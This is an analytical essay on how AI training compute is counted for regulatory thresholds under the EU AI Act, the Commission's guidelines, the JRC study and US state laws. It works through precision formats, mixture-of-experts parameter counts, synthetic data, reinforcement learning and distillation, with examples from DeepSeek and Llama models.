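Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the following addition as one instruction, called a fused multiply-add. Sevilla and colleagues warn that some profilers, programs that measure what software does, count this instruction as one FLOP, while chip makers normally count it as two when they state peak speeds. Epoch AI counts two, and the Commission implicitly does the same, since 6PD depends on that convention. A provider who relied on a profiler that counts one would report 7.5×10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 1.5×10^25, which would appear to put the model below the European threshold.

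Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Under this definition, a multiplication and an addition are two operations even when one instruction performs both. But "assignment", in programming, means storing a value, so on a literal reading a provider would also have to count the storing of each running total. That would make three operations per weight instead of two and turn 6PD into 9PD. Neither the Commission's formulas nor the other published methods count this way.

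Recomputation can also raise the total. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the total by about a third, from 6PD to about 8PD. A total of 8×10^24 operations would become 1.07×10^25.

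The Commission excludes recomputation from cumulative training compute, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends the same because the extra operations save memory without making the model more capable. The California and New York statutes do not mention recomputation. To exclude it, a provider using the hardware formula needs the right measure of utilisation. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practical guide to compute accounting, distinguishes model FLOP utilisation, which leaves out repeated work, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which includes every operation the chips execute. The Commission asks only for "GPU utilisation", a term common monitoring tools use for the share of time a chip is doing any work. That share can be close to 100% while the chip runs at a third of its peak speed.

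Peak speeds are ambiguous too. Nvidia's data sheet for its H100 chip lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, but this assumes that two of every four weights are zero and the chip can skip them. The peak for ordinary training, without this sparsity, is 989 trillion. The 8-bit peak without sparsity is also about 1,979 trillion. The Commission's definition of H mentions neither sparsity nor the number format, though its H100 example uses 989. The choice of peak doesn't affect the total if the provider measured utilisation against the same peak, but mixing the two peaks doubles or halves it.

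Outsiders often don't know which number format a model was trained in. Epoch AI estimates that for MedBERT, a medical language model, the missing information about number formats and chip settings could change the total count of training operations by a factor of four.

### Numerical precision

The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. The Frontier Model Forum, Epoch AI and the annex to the JRC study also count them equally. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but each halving of the bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed, so one could argue that a 4-bit operation should count for less than a 16-bit one.

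*The case for fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a LessWrong post, objects to FLOP-based accounting because a "flop" used to mean an operation on 64-bit numbers, and chip designers have since reduced the number of bits to gain speed and save power. This is a fair description of the hardware. A 4-bit operation takes much less circuitry, so two training runs with the same total number of operations can differ widely in cost and electricity use.

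However, the thresholds are supposed to track capabilities, which seem to depend much less on precision. The JRC study finds that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Agrusa and colleagues tested the more extreme case of 4-bit training on two models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens each. Their best method produced a final training loss, a measure of prediction error, less than 1.2% and 0.81% above that of 16-bit training. A 1.2% higher loss corresponds to roughly a fifth less compute under Kaplan's scaling law and roughly a third less under Chinchilla's. These conversions are crude, but both differences are far smaller than the factor of four that weighting operations by speed would suggest.

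Equal counting also prevents a developer from lowering its total by changing the number format. But as low-precision chips become more common, a fixed threshold covers cheaper training runs.

### How common 8-bit and 4-bit training is in 2026

Epoch AI surveyed published models in May 2025 and found that a 16-bit format called BF16 was dominant and 8-bit training was just emerging (*Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, 2025). It expected 8-bit training to become standard by around 2028 if past patterns held. It could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models, because many developers of prominent recent models had published few details.

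Eight-bit training is now well established among developers of large open models. DeepSeek-V3 showed that it worked at 671 billion parameters, and *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) calls low precision a standard technique. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) still describes BF16 as standard practice, but describes 8-bit formats as essential for training large mixture-of-experts models efficiently.

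Four-bit training is newer. In June 2026, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reported what Nvidia believed to be the largest stable 4-bit training run so far. After 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, Nvidia copied the model and trained the copy with 16-bit numbers for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. This probably understates how much 4-bit training raises the loss, because each copy started from weights that 4-bit training had produced.

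Agrusa and colleagues still see no definitive method. Their 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when they used 4-bit numbers in all layers. Their successful runs kept the last 15% of layers in 16 bits. Four-bit training thus works at large scale, but few developers have publicly reported using it.

Runs described as "8-bit" or "4-bit" mix formats. According to *Delta-Matching* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 and another large model, Ling-1T, used 8-bit numbers for the big weight matrices but higher precision for the core of attention. No single peak speed fits such a run. When programs with different formats share the same chips, the JRC study recommends using the peak for the smallest format, which errs toward a higher total. A provider who counts operations from the architecture avoids this problem, because each operation counts once whatever its format.

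### Integer arithmetic and one-bit models

Integers are whole numbers, while floating-point numbers have a movable decimal point. Chips can do much of a neural network's arithmetic with integers if the software rescales the results, and researchers have trained smaller models partly this way. Article 51(2) of the AI Act, unlike the American laws, leaves out integer operations, so on a literal reading the integer part of a training run would not count toward the 10^25 threshold.

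In an April 2024 article, Lennart Heim advised the EU to write "operations", which would have matched the American wording and avoided the question of whether integer operations count. The Frontier Model Forum counts integer and floating-point operations equally. The Commission's instruction to ignore "floating-point precision" doesn't address integers. A provider of an integer-trained model might still face the argument that its operations fall under Article 3(67), which describes a floating-point number as an integer scaled by an exponent. Some integer formats attach a shared scale of this kind to each block of numbers. If the argument failed, the Commission could still designate the model on other grounds. The question matters little in practice as long as nearly all large training runs use floating-point formats.

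BitNet, a 2023 design from Microsoft researchers, goes further and reduces each weight to plus or minus one when the model uses it. Multiplying by such a weight only keeps or flips a sign, so most of the computation is addition and subtraction. In its main text, the JRC study suggests that this could reduce the formula from 6PD to as little as 0.16PD. By that formula, a model with a conventional total of 3×10^26 FLOP would count as 8×10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold.

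In a footnote, using figures from the BitNet paper for a model with 30 billion parameters, the JRC team put the energy for 16-bit arithmetic at 7.66 picojoules (5.21 for multiplication and 2.45 for addition) and the energy for BitNet at 0.20 picojoules. The ratio is 38.3, and six divided by 38.3 is about 0.16.

This calculation measures energy, but the threshold is set in operations, and an addition that uses a thirtieth of the energy is still one operation. If energy determined the count, 8-bit operations would also have to count for less than 16-bit ones, which contradicts the study's annex. The footnote also describes the result as an estimate for inference (running a finished model), but the factor of six applies to training, and a forward pass alone takes 2P operations per token. BitNet training also keeps high-precision copies of the weights and high-precision gradients, because one-bit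 weights are too coarse to adjust in small steps.

The same passage recommends counting the operations actually performed. Without multiplications, the forward pass would take about P operations per token, and so would passing the error back through the one-bit weights. Calculating the adjustments would still take 2P. The total would be about 4PD on hardware designed for one-bit weights, and the usual 6PD on ordinary chips, which perform the multiplications anyway. Counting this way could therefore lower the total for a BitNet model near a threshold by about a third, rather than by a factor of 38.

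### How closely the two methods agree

Using Epoch AI's database, the JRC study compares both methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They correlate strongly (R² of 0.897), but this mostly shows that both methods distinguish small models from large ones. Near a threshold, the size of the gap matters more. If the gap were average, a model at 8×10^24 operations by one method would be at 1.1×10^25 by the other. The study also cites earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two. In the new comparison, a gap one standard deviation above the average would exceed that.

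Experts disagree about which method regulators should prefer. The JRC study favors hardware records because they are simple, cover any training technique and reveal less about a model's design. The Frontier Model Forum considers the calculation from the architecture more precise and often preferable. Epoch AI also prefers that calculation where the details are available, since hardware estimates typically require a guess about utilisation. The JRC study's reasons are sensible for a provider with its own measurements, but an outsider who has only the published chip hours can estimate compute much less reliably, as one of the Commission's examples shows.

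### The Commission's Model H

The Commission describes Model H as a language model with one billion parameters whose developer used 370,000 hours on H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. It assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989×10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6×10^23 FLOP.

The guidelines list this as 6.5×10^23, the highest total among the eight examples and well above 10^23.

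The Commission doesn't name the model, but the details match Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the published description of a model that Meta released in September 2024. It lists 1.23 billion parameters, up to 9 trillion training tokens and 370,000 hours on the same type of chip. The Commission's other formula gives

6 × 1.23×10^9 × 9×10^12 ≈ 6.6×10^22 FLOP.

This is a tenth of the hardware estimate and below 10^23. Since Meta gives 9 trillion as a maximum, the true figure for the main training run may be lower still.

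For the two results to agree, the chips would have had to run at 5% of their peak speed. Small models often run inefficiently on large chips, but 5% is far below the usual range of 20% to 60%. Attention explains little of the gap. Including it would raise the total to about 8×10^22 at a context of 8,192 tokens, and to only 3×10^23 even if all the training used the maximum context of 128,000 tokens.

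Meta trained a larger model in the same family, Llama 3.2 3B, on the same amount of data. It has 2.6 times as many parameters but took 460,000 chip hours, only 24% more than the smaller model. If each model needed a fixed number of hours plus an amount proportional to its parameters, the fixed part would be about 314,000 hours, and the rest would imply a utilisation of about 33%, which is quite normal. Two data points can't confirm this pattern, but they suggest that most of the smaller model's 370,000 hours went to something other than the arithmetic in 6PD.

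Distillation is the most obvious candidate for explaining the gap. Meta trained both small models partly to imitate the predictions of two larger ones, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* divides the compute involved in distillation into training the small model, training the large one, and running the large one to produce its predictions. But Meta lists a total of 86,000 hours for producing the predictions in a separate column, so the 370,000 hours apparently exclude that work. Loading the stored predictions, later rounds of fine-tuning, or time lost to failures and waiting could account for part of the gap. Meta's description doesn't break the hours down any further.

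| Calculation for Llama 3.2 1B | Result in FLOP | Side of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD | 6.6×10^22 | Below |
| 6PD plus attention at 8,192 tokens | 8.1×10^22 | Below |
| Chip hours at 30% utilisation | 4.0×10^23 | Above |
| Chip hours at 50% utilisation | 6.6×10^23 | Above |
| Chip hours at 50%, with the peak speed for sparse weights | 1.3×10^24 | Above |
| Harmonic mean of 6PD and chip hours at 50% | 1.2×10^23 | Above |

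The last row combines the two estimates by taking their harmonic mean, as the annex to the JRC study recommends. This average stays closer to the smaller number. Here, it doesn't match any plausible account of what Meta's chips did. When two estimates differ by a factor of ten, at least one rests on a wrong assumption or covers different work, and averaging them hides the problem.

6PD is the more credible estimate of the operations that trained the small model itself, because Meta published both inputs and the formula requires no guess about utilisation. The hardware estimate depends on a utilisation that Meta never reported, and any value above 7.6% would put the model over the threshold. The Commission allows providers an error of 30%, which is far too small to cover the difference. The Commission also used this list to justify 10^23 as typical compute for a billion-parameter model. With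 6.6×10^22 FLOP, Model H would have the lowest total on the list.

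## Mixture-of-experts models: total or active parameters

The formula 6PD assumes that every token passes through every parameter. In several of the largest open-weight models of 2026, each token passes through only 3 to 6% of the parameters. These mixture-of-experts models have both a total parameter count and a count of the active parameters that process one token. Using the wrong count for P can change the estimate of training compute by a factor of 20 or 30.

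### How the router works

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same block. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the block in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts, plus a router that picks a few of them for each token.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the procedure for one such model. Of its 61 layers, 58 have 256 routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. A token arrives at a layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, u. The router multiplies u by a stored list for each routed expert and turns each result into a score between 0 and 1. It then picks the eight experts with the highest scores and rescales these scores to add up to one. The output is

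h = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u),

where S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts and g₁ to g₈ are their rescaled scores. The software skips the other 248 experts for this token, in both the forward and the backward pass. The next layer has its own experts and its own router.

If a router kept picking the same experts, the others would learn very little. DeepSeek therefore adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. With an even load, each routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 processes 8/256 of the tokens, or about 460 billion out of 14.8 trillion.

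### DeepSeek-V3 on both sides of the threshold

Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's weights are in its experts. The layer dimensions in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) give the following breakdown.

| Part of the model | Total weights | Weights used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 billion | 20.4 billion |
| Shared experts | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
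| Attention | 11.4 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks in the first three layers | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Embedding table and output head | 1.9 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Routers | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Total | 671.0 billion | 37.6 billion |

DeepSeek gives the active count as 37 billion. Without the embedding table, it would be 36.6 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the two possible values of P give

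6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP (active),

6 × 671×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 6.0×10^25 FLOP (total).

The estimate from active parameters is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and the estimate from total parameters is six times the threshold. Only the first estimates the computation that DeepSeek's chips performed. The second assumes that every routed expert processed all 14.8 trillion tokens, when each processed about 1/32 of them.

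The hardware records confirm this. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pre-training on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in the relevant number formats. If the chips had run at their 16-bit peak the whole time, they could have performed 9.5×10^24 operations. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak and raises the limit to 1.9×10^25. The estimate from total parameters is more than three times that higher limit. The estimate from active parameters implies a utilisation of 35% against the 16-bit peak, or 17% against the 8-bit peak, which is believable.

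The active count also leaves out some computation. Attention adds roughly 14% at the context length of about 4,000 tokens that DeepSeek used in pre-training, bringing the total to about 3.7×10^24 operations. Weight updates involve all 671 billion parameters but happen only once per batch. Most batches contained about 63 million tokens, so even at 15 operations per weight, the updates make up less than a millionth of the total.

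### Newer open-weight models

The same calculation works for any model whose developer publishes both parameter counts and the number of training tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives these figures for three Arcee AI models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) give them for DeepSeek's newer models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6PD with active | 6PD with total |
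|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6.0×10^22 | 3.6×10^23 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8×10^23 | 1.6×10^24 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3×10^24 | 4.1×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10^24 | 5.5×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3×10^24 | 1.5×10^26 |
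| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 | 3.2×10^26 |

The last four models are below 10^25 when training compute is calculated with active parameters and above it with total parameters. With total parameters, the last two would also exceed the American threshold of 10^26. Trinity Nano is below the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 with active parameters and above it with total parameters. Its active count is at the one billion parameters in recital 98, and its total is six times that.

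DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to the European threshold even with the correct parameter count. The formula puts its training compute 3% below 10^25 FLOP, but it leaves out attention and an extra prediction module like the one in DeepSeek-V3, each of which could add several percent. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, also counts toward the European total. Including all of this compute would probably put the model above the threshold.

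For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, even the terms "active" and "total" are ambiguous. DeepSeek divided the model's 40 layers in half. When the model reads a prompt, most tokens skip most of the computation in the second half, so only 8 billion parameters are active per token. When it writes an answer, each token uses both halves, or 16 billion parameters. In training, the model predicts the next token at every position, so 16 billion is the right figure for 6PD. Using 8 billion would halve the result to 2.2×10^24.

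The total of 552 billion excludes 196 billion parameters in Engram, a set of tables from which the model looks up entries based on the input text. Including them brings the total to 748 billion. Like an embedding table, Engram adds many parameters but very little arithmetic.

DeepSeek says its new model uses a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters, which matches neither count for the new model: 16 billion is about a third of V4-Pro's 49 billion, and 8 billion is about a sixth. A quarter fits the average of the two counts, 12 billion.

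### What the legal texts say

Article 51(2) of the AI Act refers to the computation used for training, and experts that are skipped perform no computation. The European Commission offers the formula 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters, only for "some dense" large language models. For other models, its general method multiplies the number of passes by the number of operations in each pass. A provider who sets P to 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3 is applying the formula to a kind of model it wasn't meant for.

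The Commission's annex has no formula for mixture-of-experts models. In its version of 6PD, the JRC study defines the parameter count as the number of parameters active in each forward pass. This recommendation does not bind the Commission, but it matches what researchers do. The California and New York laws refer to the "computing power" used for training, which also suggests counting active parameters. If a mixture is built from already trained models, it is a separate question whether their earlier training counts.

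According to the JRC study, the hardware method is simpler here because experts that the software skips use no chip time. This holds only if the provider measures utilisation correctly. For DeepSeek-V3, calculating utilisation from total parameters would give about 630% of the 16-bit peak. A figure above 100% would at least alert the provider to the mistake.

It is still unclear which number a provider should report when the law requires the number of parameters, because Annexes XI and XIII don't specify total or active. DeepSeek-V3 could be reported as having 671 billion parameters (total) or 37 billion (active). Some developers put both numbers in the model's name. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model called 375B-A23B, which has 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. A provider could easily report both numbers in its documentation.

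### Zeros inside the weight matrices

Nvidia's chips can also skip two of every four neighbouring weights if those two are zero, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. The JRC study recommends counting only operations on non-zero weights, which would reduce the training compute estimate from 6PD to 3PD if P includes the zeros.

The study's count is probably too low for training. Unless the software also skips the zeros when calculating the weight adjustments, that step would still take 2P operations per token, as with BitNet, and the total would be 4PD. A dense model at 1.8×10^25 operations would fall to 1.2×10^25 under the 4PD count and to 9×10^24 under the study's.

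For the hardware method, the study calls for the corresponding peak speed. This is ambiguous because the sparse peak on a data sheet includes operations the chip skips. A provider who wants to count only the operations performed should use the ordinary peak and measure utilisation against it.

### How much compute sparse models save

Active parameters are the right measure of how much computation a model does, but they are a weaker indicator of what it can do. Extra experts give a model more room to store what it learns while adding almost no computation per token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that with a fixed amount of compute, models with a larger share of inactive experts reached a lower training loss. The best of these models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they could be trained on more tokens with the same compute.

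Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the saving directly. They define a model's efficiency leverage as

EL = C_dense / C_MoE,

the compute a dense model needs to reach a certain loss, divided by the compute a mixture needs to reach the same loss. The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they kept the computation per token constant and increased the number of experts from 2 to 256, so that the share of experts active for each token fell from 100% to 0.8%. At every budget from 10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP, the model with the smallest share had the lowest loss. The saving also grew with the budget.

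Their fitted formula predicted a compute saving of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP for a model with about 3% of its experts active. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the mixture took 5.1×10^21 FLOP and the dense model 3.7×10^22. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the mixture's average benchmark score was slightly higher, at 45.5 against 44.0.

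The average hides some large differences. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the mixture scored only 35.7 against the dense model's 48.0, while on one coding test it led by 16 points. Abnar and colleagues also found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same training loss. They suspect this is because sparser models do less computation per token. In their tests, letting models write out intermediate steps helped mixtures more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. A sevenfold saving at equal loss may therefore not carry over to every ability a regulator might care about.

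Hardware also limits how sparse developers can make their models. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) of Amazon fitted a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At a fixed 3.3×10^21 FLOP, the predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest design in their range, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. But sparser models use chips less efficiently, partly because the chips have to send tokens to one another to reach the right experts, so savings in FLOP can overstate savings in chip time. When the researchers instead fixed the hardware, at four servers of Nvidia B200 chips for five days, a less sparse model had the lowest predicted loss.

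Sparse models also seem to need more fresh data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense and mixture-of-experts models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, and finds that the mixture-of-experts models overfit more when training repeats data. Developers who run short of new text may therefore gain less from adding experts.

Published models show an even larger gap than these experiments. Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the 3.8×10^25 FLOP that Meta used for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's tests of the two base models, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (87.1 against 84.4), and on a mathematics test (61.6 against 49.0), but was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so sparsity explains only part of the gap. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is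 above the European threshold, while DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute is well below it.

### Sparse models under a fixed threshold

A fixed compute threshold applies to dense models at a lower level of ability than to mixture-of-experts models. If a mixture needs a seventh of the compute, one trained with 1.4×10^24 FLOP would match a dense model at the 10^25 threshold, and one trained at the threshold would match a dense model at 7×10^25. The saving may be larger at this scale, since it roughly doubles between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP under the formula from Tian and colleagues, but 10^25 is far beyond the budgets they tested.

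Switching to total parameters would overcorrect. In the Ant Group test, the mixture-of-experts model performed about as well as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which is seven times the mixture's active count but about a third of its total. Using the total in 6PD would give 1.05×10^23 FLOP, nearly three times the dense model's figure.

Developers can also easily change the total parameter count without doing more training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 256 routed experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, and the same 33 billion active parameters. Under a rule based on total parameters, the same training run would count for about a third more.

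Total parameters are more useful where the Commission can weigh them against other evidence, as it can when it designates a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold under Annex XIII. This could matter for a model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek found its base version comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, although its pre-training took less than half as much compute. DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the new design, and neither total nor active parameters reflect data quality.

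## What counts as training: synthetic data, reinforcement learning, distillation and merging

A developer that can count the operations in one training run still has to decide which other computations belong in the model's total. Besides that run, it may use another model to write training text, reward the new model for good attempts at problems, or build the new model partly from weights it trained earlier. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. More detailed rules disagree about what to count, sometimes by enough that the same model would be above the European threshold under one rule and below it under another.

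### Two definitions of training compute

The European Commission uses the term "training compute" in two senses. When a provider checks whether its model has systemic risk, the term means cumulative training compute, which generally covers all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. For other models, it covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The narrower definition therefore applies to the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. If a developer uses 9×10^22 FLOP to train a small model and 5×10^22 to generate private text for it, the model stays below the threshold, although the total is 1.4×10^23.

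Under the recital, whether compute counts depends on what the developer intended. A provider could argue that safety fine-tuning, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, isn't meant to enhance the model's capabilities. The Commission leaves little room for this argument, because it tells providers to count any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, whatever its purpose. The JRC study also advises against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

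The JRC study proposes that, in doubtful cases, a computation should count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the current state of that model.

The second question matters for systems like AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. For each move, the program used about 5.4×10^13 operations to search for good continuations and about 10^11 to train on the move. Counting only the parameter updates would leave out 99.8% of these operations. The JRC study counts the search because its results were tailored to the program's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model.

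### How the rules compare

The table below uses several terms from later stages of training. Rollouts are the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and a reward model is a separate model that scores them. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one set, for example by averaging them.

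The three American laws, in California, New York and Illinois, have the same counting clause. For Illinois, the clause appears in the General Assembly's bill text, and Latham & Watkins confirm that the enacted law uses it with the 10^26 threshold. The clause lists what the total "shall include" but doesn't rule out counting other things, so "no rule" in the last column means a developer would have to argue from this general wording.

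| Item | The Commission's guidelines | JRC study | Frontier Model Forum | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Count the generation of private data, exclude that of publicly accessible data | Exclude if other models could reuse the data | No rule | No rule |
| Discarded samples | Count for private data | Exclude with the rest of data generation | No rule | No rule |
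| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Count under the general rule | Count | No rule | Count as part of reinforcement learning |
| Reward models | Exclude training; running them apparently counts | Exclude training if the reward model stays fixed; count running it | No rule | No rule |
| Teacher models | Exclude training; running them apparently counts | Exclude training; count predictions made for the student | No rule | No rule |
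| Failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude discarded versions and branches | No rule |
| Evaluations | Exclude if purely diagnostic | Exclude under the two questions | No rule | No rule |
| Merged weights | Count the training of all the combined weights | Count a shared base once, plus each model's own later training | Count everything if the developer trains the result further | No specific rule |
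| Mixtures built from trained models | Sum | Maximum | Sum, if the developer trains the result further | No specific rule |

The JRC study excludes synthetic data because a finished dataset can train any number of models, as human writing can. Auditors would also struggle to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, and from which one. This exclusion conflicts with recital 111, as the study acknowledges. The Commission had less freedom because it was interpreting the Act. It chose a compromise that exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

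The disagreement about discarded samples follows from this. A developer may have a model generate 100 answers and train only on the best ten. The Commission counts the compute used for all 100, because the developer needed them to find those ten. The JRC study cites the same practice as a reason to exclude data generation, since the compute needed per training example can vary enormously with the strictness of the filter. This variation isn't much of a problem for a developer that logs everything its own models generate.

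Compute for synthetic data is harder to count when another company's model generated the data. A developer that pays for access to such a model knows how many tokens it received, but usually not how many active parameters produced them. The JRC study mentions UltraFeedback, a dataset generated by 17 models, many of them closed. UltraFeedback is public, so the Commission would exclude it. If a provider buys private synthetic data, the Commission's guidelines appear to require counting the compute used to generate it, but they give no method for estimating that compute.

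Failed experiments cause the least disagreement. The Frontier Model Forum excludes them because the final model doesn't explicitly include anything from the discarded branches, and the JRC study describes them as contributing to the field in general. The Commission words its exclusion more narrowly, covering compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That wording is awkward in 2026 because, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If an AI agent runs a thousand small experiments and uses the results to choose the settings for the final run, no human has learned the lesson, so on a literal reading the experiments would count.

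Evaluation can also be hard to separate from training. If a developer tests a model for dangerous answers and then trains it on the transcripts, the test has produced training data.

Developers also use models to select training data. Rating 50 trillion tokens of web text with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 7×10^23 FLOP. The JRC study excludes data preprocessing. The Commission doesn't mention preprocessing but would arguably count it under the general rule.

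### A worked example with synthetic data

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The formula 6PD gives

6 × 100×10^9 × 12×10^12 = 7.2×10^24 FLOP.

To produce part of the training data, the developer had an existing dense model with 400 billion parameters write 10 trillion tokens. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so this adds

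2 × 400×10^9 × 10×10^12 = 8×10^24 FLOP.

Generating the data therefore took more compute than the training. Suppose the developer kept 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens and had originally trained the larger model on 15 trillion.

| What the developer counts | Total in FLOP | Side of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| The JRC study's rule, whether the data are private or public | 7.2×10^24 | Below |
| The Commission's rule, publicly accessible data | 7.2×10^24 | Below |
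| Training plus the samples the developer kept | 8.8×10^24 | Below |
| The Commission's rule, private data | 1.52×10^25 | Above |
| Training, all samples and the training of the larger model | 5.1×10^25 | Above |

None of the guides recommends the third or the last count. The Commission's rule on discarded samples matters here because the third count, which includes only the samples the developer used, would leave the model below the threshold.

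The Commission's total also depends on the larger model's design. If it were a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters, generating the same number of tokens would take only 8×10^23 FLOP, and the total would fall to 8.0×10^24 FLOP.

Under the Commission's rule, the developer could more than halve its total by publishing the dataset. Few companies would want to give their competitors such expensive data, but one just above the threshold might. The guidelines don't specify when the data must become accessible, so it is unclear whether publication after training would be enough. They also don't cover the case where the developer publishes the 2 trillion tokens it kept but not the 8 trillion it rejected. Generating the rejected tokens took 6.4×10^24 FLOP, and counting that compute would bring the total to 1.36×10^25. The guidelines are probably best read as excluding it, because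 the Commission's rule on discarded data applies to models trained on private data.

### Reinforcement learning

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the worked example uses no synthetic data but trains on 4 trillion tokens of its own attempts at tasks. Training on those tokens adds 2.4×10^24 FLOP, for a total of 9.6×10^24. Generating them takes another 0.8×10^24 FLOP, at 2P operations per token, so counting both gives a total of 1.04×10^25.

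Rollouts account for a larger share of compute when the developer discards many of them. If the model trains on only one in ten of the tokens it generates, generation takes 20P operations for every 6P of training, or 77% of the stage's compute.

The Commission's guidelines don't mention rollouts by name. A provider should still count them toward the 10^25 threshold, because they are private synthetic data and contribute to the model's capabilities. It is less certain whether they count toward the 10^23 threshold, because generating rollouts only produces the data used to update the parameters.

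Estimating compute from chip hours also becomes harder, because chips typically achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when they generate text than when they train on it. In an analysis of development costs, Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 6 million H100 hours for each stage, with a utilisation of 30% for pre-training and 10% for reinforcement learning, the total is 8.5×10^24 FLOP. If the developer applied 30% to all 12 million hours, it would report 1.28×10^25 FLOP. The Commission's average utilisation gives the right total only if the provider also measures utilisation during reinforcement learning.

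Developers also train auxiliary models for this stage, such as reward models and value functions (models that predict how well an attempt will turn out). The Commission excludes the compute for training these models but does not exclude the compute for running them. The JRC study takes the same approach to auxiliary models that stay fixed. If two models train against each other and both keep improving, it counts the compute for training both.

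Some of these distinctions concern tiny amounts of compute. The JRC study gives the example of preference tuning for the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 405B, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The study excludes the compute used to generate and rate the answers, because other developers could reuse them. It counts the compute used to calculate the probabilities that the starting version of the model assigned to each answer, because these are useless for other models. The counted operations total about 5×10^20, roughly 0.001% of the 4×10^25 used in the original training, yet they helped raise the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The JRC study would let developers leave such small items out of their detailed records.

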